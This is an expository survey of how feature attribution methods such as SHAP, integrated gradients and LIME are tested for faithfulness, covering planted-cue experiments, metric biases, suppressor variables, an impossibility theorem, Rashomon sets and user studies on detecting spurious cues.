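Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks to distinguish similar species of birds, each with one of five planted changes, such as a watermark or a shift in colour. Seventy of the networks were more than 95% accurate. None of the five attribution methods consistently assigned close to 100% of the attribution to the changed area. SHAP did best, assigning it an average of 69% when the area covered 40% of the image. A random heatmap would have assigned it 40%, so SHAP was better than chance, but it assigned nearly a third of the attribution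 to pixels that contained no useful information.

This test provides more direct evidence than the others because the researchers know where the correct answer lies. But it applies to networks trained on an artificial task with only one useful cue. A real classifier may combine a tag with evidence from the lungs, and researchers then don't know how much of the attribution each should receive. The engineer also can't use the test on the classifier she plans to release, because planting a cue requires training a different classifier.

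Planted cues have become more common in recent evaluations. *AttributionLab* (2023) uses a fully synthetic setting, which makes the test easier to control but, as the paper acknowledges, may look primitive beside real data. *XAI-Units* (2025) is a collection of unit tests for attribution methods. *Short-circuiting Shortcuts* (2025) uses planted cues in text to compare integrated gradients and LIME with a new method. *Hide and Seek* (2026) varies how often the planted cue is available, from 0% to 100% of cases. As a classifier relies more on the cue and less on the real concepts in the image, the scores of those concepts should fall.

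*Which Modality Decides?* (2026) planted a hospital token in X-rays for a classifier that also reads text. Adding the token shifted the larger share of the attribution from the text (71.7%) to the image (77.7%). Across its experiments, the method flagged every prediction driven by a cue in the image and 73.8% of those driven by a cue in the text, with no false alarms. But each test group had at most 15 inputs, so the true error rates could be quite different.

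A passage with a known answer is weaker ground truth than a forced cue. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, joined an unrelated story to a scientific text that answered a question, and counted attribution to the scientific part as correct. One question was where in a plant photosynthesis mainly takes place. A language model may be able to answer this without the text, in which case a faithful attribution need not highlight the answer. The published scores are also hard to interpret. Each is defined as one share of the attribution minus another, so none could exceed 1, but some are as high as 5.1.

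### When a method keeps more text

In January 2026, Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, identified a bias in two tests for language models. The tests, called Soft-NS and Soft-NC, were an attempt to avoid the abrupt changes of ordinary deletion. Instead of deleting tokens in order, Soft-NS keeps each token with a probability equal to its score, on a scale from 0 to 1, and replaces the others with zeros. It then computes

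Soft-NS = max(0, D₀ − D) / D₀

where D is the distance between the model's next-word probabilities for the full text and for the thinned text, and D₀ is the distance when every token is zero. If D₀ is 0.8 and D is 0.6, the result is 0.25. Soft-NC instead removes each token with a probability equal to its score and computes D/D₀, so a larger change is better.

The Soft-NS and Soft-NC tests tend to favor methods with higher average scores, because the average determines how much text remains. On a 200-token review, a method with an average score of 0.1 keeps about 20 tokens in the Soft-NS test, and one with an average of 0.4 keeps about 80. The second method will probably preserve the model's prediction better, even if it is no better at identifying the important tokens. In the Soft-NC test, a higher average removes more text, which also tends to improve the result.

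The proposed correction raises every score to a power α, chosen so that the average equals a fixed target π. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = ½ they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53. The tokens stay in the same order, and every method now keeps the same expected number of them. Huang and Chan repeat the test for targets between 0.05 and 0.95 and use the area under the resulting curve.

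The table shows the effect on film reviews. The original results are for Llama-3.1-8B, and the corrected places are for that model and Mistral-7B. Places are out of eight methods. Value zeroing blanks each token's internal representation in turn. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

| Method | Words kept on average | Original Soft-NS | Original place | Corrected place, depending on the model |
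|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 | 1st | 3rd or 5th |
| Random scores | 80 | 0.132 | 2nd | 8th |
| Integrated gradients | 18 | 0.089 | 3rd | 4th or 7th |
| Attention weights | 17 | 0.052 | 7th | 1st or 2nd |
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 | 8th | 1st or 2nd |

Before the correction, random scores beat every established method, which is good evidence that the test was measuring something other than faithfulness. After the correction, random scores came last, and the two methods that had kept the least text ranked highest. Averaged over five datasets, random scores also came last on corrected Soft-NS for both models, and no method was clearly best.

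The correction works less well for Soft-NC. Random scores still beat attention weights on average for one model and plain gradients for the other. Grad-ELLM came first on both models, but its lead on one was only 0.520 to 0.517. On the other, its lead depended on a set of yes-or-no questions with unusually large values, and without that set attention and value zeroing would have been ahead. Huang and Chan also had Grad-ELLM use whichever number of layers worked best for each dataset and model, which probably gave it an advantage.

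Even with the correction, the thinned inputs contain zeroed tokens that never occur in ordinary text. Huang and Chan also found that methods generally outperformed random scores only when the target was above about one half. They don't know whether the methods rank the most important words badly or the models need more context to do the task.

Ordinary deletion and insertion avoid the problem of retained text because every method deletes or restores the same number of tokens at each step. In Huang and Chan's deletion and insertion tests, random scores came last or second to last. Researchers still use the uncorrected Soft-NC and Soft-NS tests. In April 2026, Pramanik and colleagues used them to compare their method with nine others. Unless all ten methods kept similar amounts of text, some of the differences between them may reflect their average attribution scores rather than their faithfulness.

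## What an attribution score does not imply

Even if an attribution passes all of these tests and every score is exactly right, people tend to draw conclusions that go beyond the scores and could be wrong. An engineer who sees the corner of a film highlighted may conclude that the classifier has learned a spurious cue. Someone refused a loan may see that income had a large effect on the decision and conclude that earning a little more would help. A biologist may conclude that a highlighted gene is related to a disease.

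### Inputs that cancel noise

*Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) contains a very small example. The first input is the label s plus some unrelated noise n, and the second is the noise alone:

x₁ = s + n, x₂ = n

The best model subtracts the second input from the first and recovers the label exactly. With s = 1 and n = 2, the inputs are s + n = 3 and n = 2, and the output is 1. Relative to a baseline of zero, integrated gradients, occlusion and Shapley values all give scores of 3 and −2. The second input gets a substantial score, although it does not predict the label on its own. It is a suppressor variable, as is the brightness of a film's empty corner when a classifier subtracts it from the brightness of the lung.

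Noise rarely cancels this completely. *Explainable AI needs formal notions of explanation correctness* (Haufe, Wilming and colleagues, 2024) describes a version in which the label is +1 or −1, the first input is the label plus noise, and the second input is only noise, which correlates with the noise in the first. Suppose both noises are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear model then subtracts 0.8 times the second input from the first, which reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.6. The accuracies of this model and of models with only one of the inputs are as follows.

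| Inputs available | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| First only | 84% |
| Second only | 50% |
| Both | 95% |

A good model therefore has to give the second input a large weight. Haufe and colleagues give blood pressure and age as a realistic example. A disease may be related to blood pressure but not to age. A model may still need the patient's age to judge whether a reading is high, because normal blood pressure rises with age. Haufe and colleagues also collect results showing that gradients, layer-wise relevance propagation, LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients all give non-zero scores to suppressors such as age. Choosing a simpler model doesn't help, because even linear models give suppressors non-zero weights.

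The usual tests of faithfulness don't detect this. In the example, replacing the second input with its average lowers the model's accuracy from 95% to 84%, so any method that ranks that input highly scores well on a deletion test. Retraining doesn't change the result, since a new model trained on only the first input also reaches 84%. Haufe and colleagues regard this as a defect in the tests.

Giving n a nonzero score is a defect only if the scores are supposed to identify inputs that predict the label. The model uses n. In the first example, changing the second input from 2 to 0 changes the output from 1 to 3, as the score of −2 implies. The score correctly identifies which parts of the input produced this prediction, but it doesn't show whether those parts are relevant to the task.

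Haufe and colleagues doubt that "using" is even the right word. In real data, the noise n never changes in the second input alone. If n rises by 1, both inputs rise by 1 and the output stays the same. The output's dependence on the second input appears only when someone artificially changes that input without changing the first. On an X-ray, a longer exposure would change the lung and the corner equally, so the classifier's score would not change.

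Which experiment matters depends on what could go wrong. A doctor who worries that differences in exposure distort the diagnoses can be reassured, but an engineer who plans to install the classifier at another hospital still has reason to worry, because technicians there might crop the films or blacken the corners. The classifier can fail because of the corner even though the corner isn't a spurious cue. For example, if the lung region measures 7 and the corner 4, blackening the corner changes the score from 7 − 4 = 3 to 7 − 0 = 7.

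*cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that some inputs are informative only in combination, so it is not enough to check whether each highlighted input predicts the label by itself. For example, a label might be 1 when exactly one of two switches is on. Neither switch predicts the label alone, but together they determine it, so the check would wrongly dismiss both as suppressors.

*cc-Shapley* defines suppressors by cause and effect instead. In the small example, s and n both affect the first input, which makes it a collider. The two causes are unrelated overall, but among cases where the first input is 3, a larger n means a smaller s. The second input therefore becomes informative once the first is known. To distinguish this from a direct connection with the label, an analyst needs to know how the data arose, which can't be learned from the model's weights.

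### Salience or informativeness

Another possibility is that scores mostly follow whatever stands out in the image. In February 2026, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues tested this in *Feature salience* with 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs. They made three training sets. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it predicted the label. In the second, it appeared on half of each, and in the third it didn't appear at all. They trained 25 networks on each set, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points. The table shows the average AUC.

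| Training photographs | Tested with watermarks mostly on dogs | Tested with watermarks on half of each | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Watermarks mostly on dogs | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Watermarks on half of each | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The first group of networks relied on the watermark, since their AUC fell by 0.13 when it no longer predicted the label. The second group did about equally well in every test. If attributions reveal spurious cues, the watermark should get much higher attribution scores in the first group.

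Clark and colleagues took each test photograph with and without the watermark and computed

relative importance = average score in the watermark's area / average score in the whole image

using absolute values of the scores. If the area made up 10% of the image and received 20% of the total, the ratio would be 2. It was in fact about 2 for photographs with the watermark and about 1 for those without it, whichever training set the network had learned from. Networks that had never seen a watermark in training gave it the highest scores.

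The next table compares only the first two groups of networks. It shows how much of the variation in relative importance each factor accounts for. Deconvolution is related to guided backpropagation, and Gradient SHAP approximates SHAP using gradients.

| Method | Whether the test photograph has a watermark | Whether the watermark predicted the label in training |
|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 61% | 2% |
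| Integrated gradients | 70% | 2% |
| Gradient SHAP | 68% | 2% |
| LRP, ε rule | 70% | 3% |
| LRP, α-β rule | 67% | 3% |

The effect in the last column was statistically significant and in the expected direction for every method, but it is far too small to help judge a single heatmap. An edge detector, which doesn't use the network, also picked out the watermark.

A second experiment used 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles. In one training set, Clark and colleagues darkened half of the animals and brightened half of the vehicles. Networks trained on it had an AUC of 0.97 on similar photographs and 0.64 when lightness no longer predicted the label. Four of the five methods gave lightness a larger share of the attribution for bright test photographs and a smaller share for dark ones, in every group of networks. The fifth, deconvolution, gave altered photographs extra lightness scores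 only when lightness had predicted the label.

Clark and colleagues also repeated the watermark experiment with the colour scale inverted, so that bright pixels had low numbers. The photographs contained the same information, and the networks classified them about as well. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule of LRP, the watermark now lowered the scores in the area it covered. The same happened with integrated gradients for the two groups of networks trained on watermarked photographs. This is probably the black ball problem again, because with a baseline of zero, inverting the scale means that white pixels, instead of black ones, always score zero.

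The experiments are good evidence that a watermark can be highlighted even if the network didn't learn it as a cue. They are weaker evidence that the scores have little to do with the network, because a network can react to something that was never informative. The networks trained without watermarks had an AUC of 0.90 on clean photographs but 0.85 when most of the dog photographs had a watermark. If they had ignored watermarks, the two figures would be the same. A high score for the watermark may therefore accurately reflect an unwanted reaction. Comparing each score with the change in output when the watermark is removed would help to show whether it does.

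Taking absolute values may also hide a difference between the groups. If a network has learned the cue, a watermark should shift its prediction towards "dog" for nearly every photograph. In a network that hasn't, the watermark might shift the prediction towards "dog" for some photographs and away from it for others, and the absolute scores could be just as large. Clark and colleagues chose absolute values because they wanted a measure of importance that didn't depend on the class.

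Clark and colleagues present their results as a challenge to the inference drawn from the horse pictures, where researchers took a highlighted source tag as a sign that the model relied on it. They argue that a similar heatmap could have come from a model that had learned nothing from the tag. However, the heatmaps that Lapuschkin and colleagues made of those pictures highlighted the tag only for the model that relied on it, as their editing tests confirmed. Clark and colleagues used a single type of network, with default settings for the attribution methods, and acknowledge that other types of network might give different results. If a heatmap highlights the hospital tag, the engineer still needs to run the editing test to find out whether the model relies on it.

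### What a score implies about small changes

A person refused a loan wants to know what would happen if their income were somewhat higher. That question is about the model's local behaviour, meaning how its output changes in a region around the actual input. Bilodeau and colleagues proved in a January 2024 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that some of the most popular attribution methods can be useless for answering it.

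The theorem assumes that the attribution method is complete and linear, as SHAP and integrated gradients are. Linearity means that if one model is the sum of two others, its scores are the sums of theirs. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include piecewise linear functions, which consist of straight pieces joined at bends. ReLU networks compute functions of this kind.

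A user applies some rule that takes the scores and answers yes or no, for example to the question of whether a slightly higher income would raise the output. The rule may be as clever as the user likes, and may even toss coins. Its sensitivity is the lowest probability of answering "yes" for any model where "yes" is correct, and its specificity is the lowest probability of answering "no" for any model where "no" is correct. The theorem states that

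sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1

A coin toss that ignores the scores already reaches 1, with one half for each.

A single input is enough to show the main idea of the proof. Suppose the baseline is 0 and the actual input is 2. The table gives the outputs of two models, which follow straight lines between these points.

| Model | At 0 | At 1 | At 2 | At 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
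| B | 0 | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Both models' outputs rise by 1 between the baseline and the input, so by completeness the score is 1 for both. But increasing the input beyond 2 raises model A's output and lowers model B's. A rule based only on the score has the same probability of predicting an increase for both models. If that probability is 0.9, the rule is wrong about model B 90% of the time.

The same construction works when the baseline is an average over many inputs, because model B can bend outside the region of interest until its average output matches model A's. For a model with several features, we can add up a separate function of each feature. Linearity lets us compute each function's score separately, so we can repeat the construction for every feature. As long as the region leaves some room outside it for the bends, the model can do almost anything inside the region without affecting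 the score.

The assumption about the models is essential. If the user knew that the model was a single straight line, they could calculate its slope from the score. A score of 1 for an input change of 2 would mean a slope of ½ everywhere.

The plain gradient isn't complete, which is an advantage here. At an input of 2, it is ½ for model A and −½ for model B, so its sign correctly shows whether a small increase in the input raises or lowers the output. Bilodeau and colleagues show that the gradient can succeed when the region is small enough, whereas complete and linear methods can fail however small the region is. For model B, the gradient gives the right answer until the input falls to 1, where the line bends. If a model curves smoothly and its slope changes by at most L per unit of input, a slope of size m cannot change sign within a distance of m/L, but beyond that distance the gradient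 can mislead too.

Completeness causes the problem because it ties the score to the model's output at the baseline, which may be far from the input. This makes the score a measure of contribution, and the theorem is not evidence that it measures contribution badly. The mistake is to read a contribution as a prediction about small changes to the input. The theorem also applies to using the scores to infer whether a model depends on a spurious cue, or which changes would reverse a decision.

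This is a worst-case result, however. For any rule, there are models for which it fails, but that does not imply that a bank or hospital is likely to have one. Models aren't trained to deceive the user, and in many ordinary models an input with a large positive contribution probably has a positive slope. The user may also know more than the scores, such as that the bank's model never penalises higher incomes.

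Bilodeau and colleagues therefore also ran experiments on eight datasets. With trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients often did little better than guessing at such tasks, so the failures aren't limited to functions invented for a proof. One bend was enough to cause the failure for the pair in the table, and a large network has many, but how often such failures would occur in another model is still an empirical question.

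The bank could answer the applicant's question with the direct queries that Bilodeau and colleagues recommend. If the applicant asks whether up to $5,000 more income would have changed the decision, the bank can resubmit the same application with a range of incomes up to $5,000 higher. To test changes to several inputs at once, it can sample combinations at random. If at least 5% of the combinations would reverse the decision, 59 random samples have about a 95% chance of including one that does. If the share is at least 1%, the bank needs 299 samples for the same chance.

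That is about as many runs as integrated gradients needs, and the answer is much easier to interpret. The number of runs grows with the precision the user wants. The guarantee that Bilodeau and colleagues derive can require about 20,000 runs, which take very little compute on a small credit model but a lot on a large language model.

### Correlated inputs

The biologist's mistake may come from having seen the explanation of only one model, rather than from how that model behaves. Other models can predict equally well while relying on different inputs.

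Suppose one hospital puts a tag on all its films and its scanner gives them a slight grey cast, while other hospitals' films have neither. Because the two cues always appear together, a classifier can use either or both. Three possible classifiers all return 2 on a film where each cue has the value 1. Their attribution scores, relative to a baseline of zero, are as follows.

| Classifier | Score of the tag | Score of the cast |
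|---|---|---|
| 2 × tag | 2 | 0 |
| 2 × cast | 0 | 2 |
| tag + cast | 1 | 1 |

The classifiers agree on every film in the dataset, so they have the same accuracy on any test drawn from it. Which one the engineer gets may depend on chance in training, such as the random starting weights. The attribution scores are correct in every row, but the first row does not imply that the cast is a worse predictor of the label than the tag.

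The existence of many equally good models is known as the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) defines the Rashomon set as all models whose loss is within a chosen percentage of the lowest loss. If the lowest loss is 0.20 and the tolerance is 5%, the set contains every model with a loss of up to 0.21. The paper notes that two models in the set may explain the same prediction differently.

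As a result, no ranking of inputs can be faithful, stable and complete if two models in the set order a pair of inputs differently. A faithful ranking orders the inputs as each model's own scores do, a stable ranking is the same for every model in the set, and a complete ranking never leaves two inputs tied. (Completeness here has nothing to do with scores adding up to the output.) If one model scores the tag above the cast and another does the reverse, a complete ranking still has to put one input first. Stability requires the same order for both models, so the ranking is unfaithful to one of the models.

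The impossibility argument is sound, but it isn't evidence of a flaw in SHAP or any other method. It would apply equally to a perfect measurement of what each model relies on, because a single ranking can't be true of two models that really differ.

The argument also requires the inputs to be nearly interchangeable. Suppose that a label equals input A plus noise with a variance of 1, and that input B correlates with A. Both inputs have a variance of 1. A linear model that uses B in place of A has a mean squared error of

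1 + 2 · (1 − correlation)

With a correlation of 0.99, the error is 1.02, only 2% above the best possible, so B ranks first in some models within a 5% tolerance. With a correlation of 0.9, the error is 1.20, and the only linear model within 5% in which A doesn't rank first gives the two inputs equal weight. Collecting more data can therefore settle which of two correlated inputs ranks higher, but only if the inputs sometimes differ and the user cares about small differences in accuracy.

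Some training procedures favor one correlated input over another more than they need to. Gradient boosting, a popular method for tabular data, builds decision trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the trees before it. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* (2026) presents evidence that this sequence concentrates SHAP scores on an arbitrary member of a correlated group. An input narrowly chosen for the early trees has an advantage in the later ones.

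The proposed solution, DASH, trains many models independently and averages their SHAP scores. In the earlier example, averaging the table's three rows gives the tag and the cast a score of 1 each. They tie, so the ranking gives up completeness in return for stability. *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* reports that independent training largely removed the bias when the inputs were highly correlated and the true relationship was linear. For nonlinear relationships, it was still the most effective remedy tested. The evidence comes from a preprint by DASH's developers, so independent tests would be valuable.

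A simpler option is to add up the scores of the correlated inputs and report one number for the group. The total is 2 in all three rows of the table. By completeness, the totals match whenever the models have the same output for the film and the same output at the baseline, and the remaining inputs have the same scores.

Averages and group totals suit the biologist, who wants to know which measurements carry information about a disease, not how one training run turned out. They are the wrong choice for an engineer who has to approve one particular classifier. If another hospital uses the same tag but a scanner without the grey cast, the three classifiers return 2, 0 and 1 for its films. The average explanation is the same for all three, so she can predict the result only from the classifier's own scores or from a test on films that have one cue without the other.

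## Whether explanations reveal an unknown spurious cue

An engineer who tests films with and without the tag already suspects the tag. People often recommend heatmaps for cases where nobody suspects anything, hoping that a few explanations will expose a bad model. This has happened, as with the source tag in the horse photographs. But success stories don't show how often people look at a bad model's heatmaps and notice nothing. Measuring that requires showing people explanations from a model with a known fault without telling them about the fault.

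### Huskies and wolves

The best-known study of this kind is in the 2016 paper that introduced LIME. LIME's developers trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies on 20 photographs, chosen so that every wolf was in snow and no husky was. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise.

The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's predictions but no explanations. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier mistook a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work well in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME explanations and answered the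 same questions.

| Of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 | 25 |

This is good evidence that explanations can help people notice a cue. However, snow is easy to see and name, and the students had training in how classifiers fail. They could also suspect the snow from the two mistakes, and 12 students had named it before seeing any explanation. No control group answered twice without explanations, so a second look at the pictures may account for some of the change. Every student saw a bad classifier, so the study can't show whether explanations would also have reduced trust in a good one.

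The same paper describes an experiment with two versions of the newsgroup classifier mentioned earlier. The original was 94% accurate on held-out messages but only 57.3% accurate on pages from religious and atheist websites. The other, trained after the developers had removed many of the words that don't generalise, was 88.6% accurate on the messages and 69.0% accurate on the websites. People recruited online, who were not machine-learning experts, saw explanations from both and were generally good at picking the one that did better on the websites. However, they could compare two classifiers, and an engineer often has only one.

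### A planted tag, stripe and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks to rely on a planted tag, stripes or background blur, and compared explanations from these networks with explanations from normal ones. They used hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays graded for arthritis and photographs of ten dog breeds.

To compare heatmaps, they used the structural similarity index, a measure of visual similarity that is 1 for identical images and close to 0 for unrelated ones. As a rule of thumb, they treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and anything above 0.75 as high. They computed three main measures:

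- Detection of a known cue compares the bad network's heatmap of an image that has the cue with a correct heatmap, which highlights only the cue. A high value is good.
- Cause for concern compares the bad network's heatmap of an image without the cue with a normal network's heatmap of the same image. A high value is bad, because the faulty network then looks normal.
- False alarm compares the two networks' heatmaps of an image that has the cue. A high value is bad, because the normal network then looks faulty.

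The results for bone age were as follows.

| Cue and method | Known cue | Cause for concern | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tag, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.51 |
| Tag, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Tag, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.53 |
| Tag, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Blur, gradient | 0.21 | 0.28 | 0.48 |
| Blur, SmoothGrad | 0.20 | 0.29 | 0.49 |
| Blur, integrated gradients | 0.19 | 0.24 | 0.47 |
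| Blur, guided backpropagation | 0.13 | 0.64 | 0.51 |

All four methods located the tag reasonably well on films that had it, but none located the blur. The blur result is less certain, because an appendix table gives values between 0.49 and 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison. Guided backpropagation was best at finding the tag but worst on the other two measures, which fits the earlier finding that its heatmaps hardly change when the network's weights are random.

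The false alarms are a serious problem. Adebayo and colleagues compared the normal network's heatmaps of tagged films with the correct heatmap for a network that relies on the tag, and found a similarity between 0.46 and 0.61. An engineer who saw the tag highlighted could therefore wrongly reject a classifier that does not rely on it. The watermark experiments by Clark and colleagues point to the same risk.

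Adebayo and colleagues also conclude that heatmaps of films without the tag don't reveal the fault. The table supports this only indirectly, because three of the methods score between 0.35 and 0.39 on cause for concern. That is weak similarity by the paper's own rule, so the bad network's heatmaps did look different from the normal network's. But two normal networks might also differ this much if they started training from different random weights. The engineer also has no normal network for comparison, and an unusual heatmap wouldn't show her that the problem is a tag.

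Other kinds of explanation had similar limits. TCAV measures a network's sensitivity to a concept the user names. When the researchers tested for the spurious cues, it detected the tag and the stripes but not the blur. When they tested only the parts of the hand a radiologist would examine, its results for bad and normal networks did not differ significantly. TCAV was less prone to false alarms than the heatmaps.

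The researchers also ranked training images by their estimated influence on the network's loss for a given test image. For a tagged film, the bad network's most influential training films tended to have tags too. Someone would still have to pick a tagged film and notice what the influential films had in common. A standard quality measure for these rankings is the share of top-ranked images from the same class as the test image. This share was higher for bad networks, so it could give false reassurance.

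### What 200 participants recommended

Adebayo and colleagues then tested explanations on 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model. They randomly assigned participants to two groups and warned only one group about possible spurious cues. Participants rated how likely they would be to recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The table gives the median ratings.

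| What participants saw | Unwarned, good model | Unwarned, bad model | Warned, good model | Warned, bad model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad heatmaps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV scores | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

The paper concludes that no explanation led unwarned participants to conclusively reject the bad model, and that only TCAV led warned participants to do so. A rating of 3 is the middle of the scale, so it doesn't count as a rejection.

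Explanations did, however, lower the unwarned group's rating of the bad model, from 4 without explanations to 3 with each type. The paper marks all three results as statistically significant. With SmoothGrad and TCAV, the good model still got a 4, so these participants were more cautious about only the bad model. Influential training images lowered both ratings equally, so they didn't help participants tell the models apart.

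A hospital that wants explanations to stop it from installing a bad classifier would rightly regard a rating of 3 as a failure. But the results don't show that unwarned people learn nothing from explanations. The results are also coarse, since a few people near the middle of a group can move a median by a whole point. The warned participants who saw only predictions even rated the bad model higher than the good one. TCAV's better result may be hard to repeat in practice, because TCAV can expose a cue only if someone has listed it as a concept to test.

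As in the husky study, explanations made people warier of a bad model. The students in that study had more help, because they had seen two revealing mistakes and had to say how the classifier worked.

### Information that people miss

Later in 2022, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, which separates what an explanation contains from what a person notices in it. Their method replaces the person with a second classifier, which receives one explanation at a time and predicts whether the explanation came from a network that relies on a spurious cue.

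For each type of cue, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 networks that relied on it and 100 that did not. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 networks of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. The Explainer Divergence Score is the classifier's accuracy on this test, where guessing would give 50%.

The score has a basis in information theory. If the two kinds of network are equally common, the lowest average loss that any such classifier can reach, measured in bits, is

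lowest loss = 1 − D

where D is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a measure of how much two sets of explanations differ. If bad and normal networks produce the same explanations equally often, D is 0 and the classifier can only guess. If their explanations never coincide, D is 1 and the classifier can be right every time. In practice the classifiers were seldom good enough for their loss to be a reliable estimate, so Cardozo and colleagues report accuracy instead.

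They used two sets of simple computer-generated images, one of flat shapes and one of three-dimensional scenes. The next table gives the results for a small square added to the corner of images from one class. The columns headed "clean, other classes" cover the hardest case, images that don't contain the square and don't belong to the class it appeared with in training.

| Explanation | Flat shapes, all images | Flat shapes, clean, other classes | 3D scenes, all images | 3D scenes, clean, other classes |
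|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 80% | 59% | 100% | 100% |
| Influential training images | 89% | 86% | 68% | 62% |
| Concepts extracted from the network | 72% | 58% | 60% | 56% |

Every figure is above 50%. Networks that relied on noise spread over the whole image could also be identified from their heatmaps, with an accuracy of 72% for the flat shapes and 99% for the scenes. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about a network's reliance on a spurious cue, but that people may not be able to see it.

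It is less clear what that information is. The researchers also constructed ideal heatmaps, which put all the emphasis on the cue or on the shape, as appropriate. For clean images from other classes, the ideal heatmaps were the same for both kinds of network, and the second classifier was right only 49% of the time. With real heatmaps of the scenes, it was right 100% of the time in the same situation, so it must have used something other than emphasis on the cue. The two kinds of network had learned from different images, which could change the general strength or graininess of their heatmaps. A person who noticed such a change would still not know which cue had caused it.

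The second classifier had also been trained on explanations of 140 networks, half of which had exactly this fault, so the cue was not unknown. An engineer who could train those 70 faulty networks would already know about the fault. A harder test would train the second classifier on one cue, such as the square, and test it on another.

The paper makes a stronger case against the similarity measures that Adebayo and colleagues used. In the test with ideal heatmaps, the known-cue measure barely distinguished the ideal heatmaps (1.00) from pure noise (0.97), whereas their Explainer Divergence Scores were 82% and 51%. The similarity measure may work better on X-rays, since Adebayo and colleagues report values near zero for pairs of random images. But its values evidently depend on the kind of heatmap.

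### Planted words in text

For text, the evidence comes from *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* by Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), who trained classifiers to rely on invented words inserted into short film reviews, long film reviews and online comments. In the simplest version, one invented word determined the label. In another, a word determined the label only if a second invented word was also present. In the third, the label depended on which of two invented words came first.

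The inserted examples enlarged each dataset by 20%. To check that the classifiers used the planted words, Bastings and colleagues tested them on texts whose labels depended only on those words. The classifiers were right at least 99.7% of the time, while classifiers trained on the original data were right 50% of the time. Average accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 percentage points, so the usual test on such texts would not have revealed that the classifiers relied on the planted words.

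The researchers then ranked the words in each text by their attribution scores. They measured what share of the planted words came at the top of the ranking, and how far down a reader had to go to find them all. For example, if two planted words rank first and seventh, only one is in the top two, so the share is one half, and a reader would have to check seven words to find both.

Popular methods did poorly in some configurations even with simple cues, while a method that others had judged too simplistic worked very well for BERT. Details such as the baseline, or whether the method explained the raw score or the probability, could have a large effect. In one real film review, one gradient method gave the name "eastwood" the highest score of any word, integrated gradients gave it a middling score, and LIME gave it the lowest. A developer checking whether the classifier relied on actors' names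 could have found support for either answer.

These tests are easier than an engineer's task because every test text contained the planted cue and a program that knew the planted words did the checking. People also have to work out what a set of highlighted words means. Bastings and colleagues mention film-review classifiers that largely ignore the rest of a review if it contains a phrase such as "3 out of 10". The number 3 is not a cue by itself, so a reader has to recognise the phrase. The removal tests found that BERT relies on the number of words that two sentences have in common. This cue is even harder to see because it would not appear as any particular highlighted word.

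### User studies from 2025 and 2026

Recent user studies show that results depend heavily on what participants know and what else they see. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), participants mark spurious concepts in image classifiers that base their predictions on concepts a person can inspect. The instructions first describe a classifier that mistook snow for a sign of wolves. For one of the classifiers, the researchers also added some potentially spurious concepts to the list. Participants in such a study have been warned about spurious cues, so their success would be little evidence that people who suspect nothing would find them.

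*"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (Correll, Havens and Nourani, July 2026) tested people who had received no warning. The model predicted that Black men would fail the bar exam and that everyone else would pass. It was 93.7% accurate, slightly worse than predicting that everyone would pass (94.8%). The 83 participants each judged eight candidates. One group saw the candidate's profile, the model's decision and a note on who had built the model. A second group also saw accuracy statistics, and a third saw all of this plus charts of the candidate's characteristics and profiles of similar candidates.

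This information was all correct but did not show what the model used. The group that saw the most information agreed with the model 82.6% of the time, compared with 69.5% for the other two groups, and trusted it significantly more than the group that saw the least. In the group that saw the least, 12 of 28 people mentioned a possible problem with race or gender, and fewer did so in the other groups. Only three of the 83 participants partly identified the important information, and nobody identified it fully.

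Correll and colleagues' study shows that accurate but irrelevant information can increase trust in a bad model. A faithful heatmap of an untagged film could have the same effect. The study is not evidence that attributions fail, because the researchers deliberately left out feature-importance scores, which would have revealed the model's reliance on race and gender.

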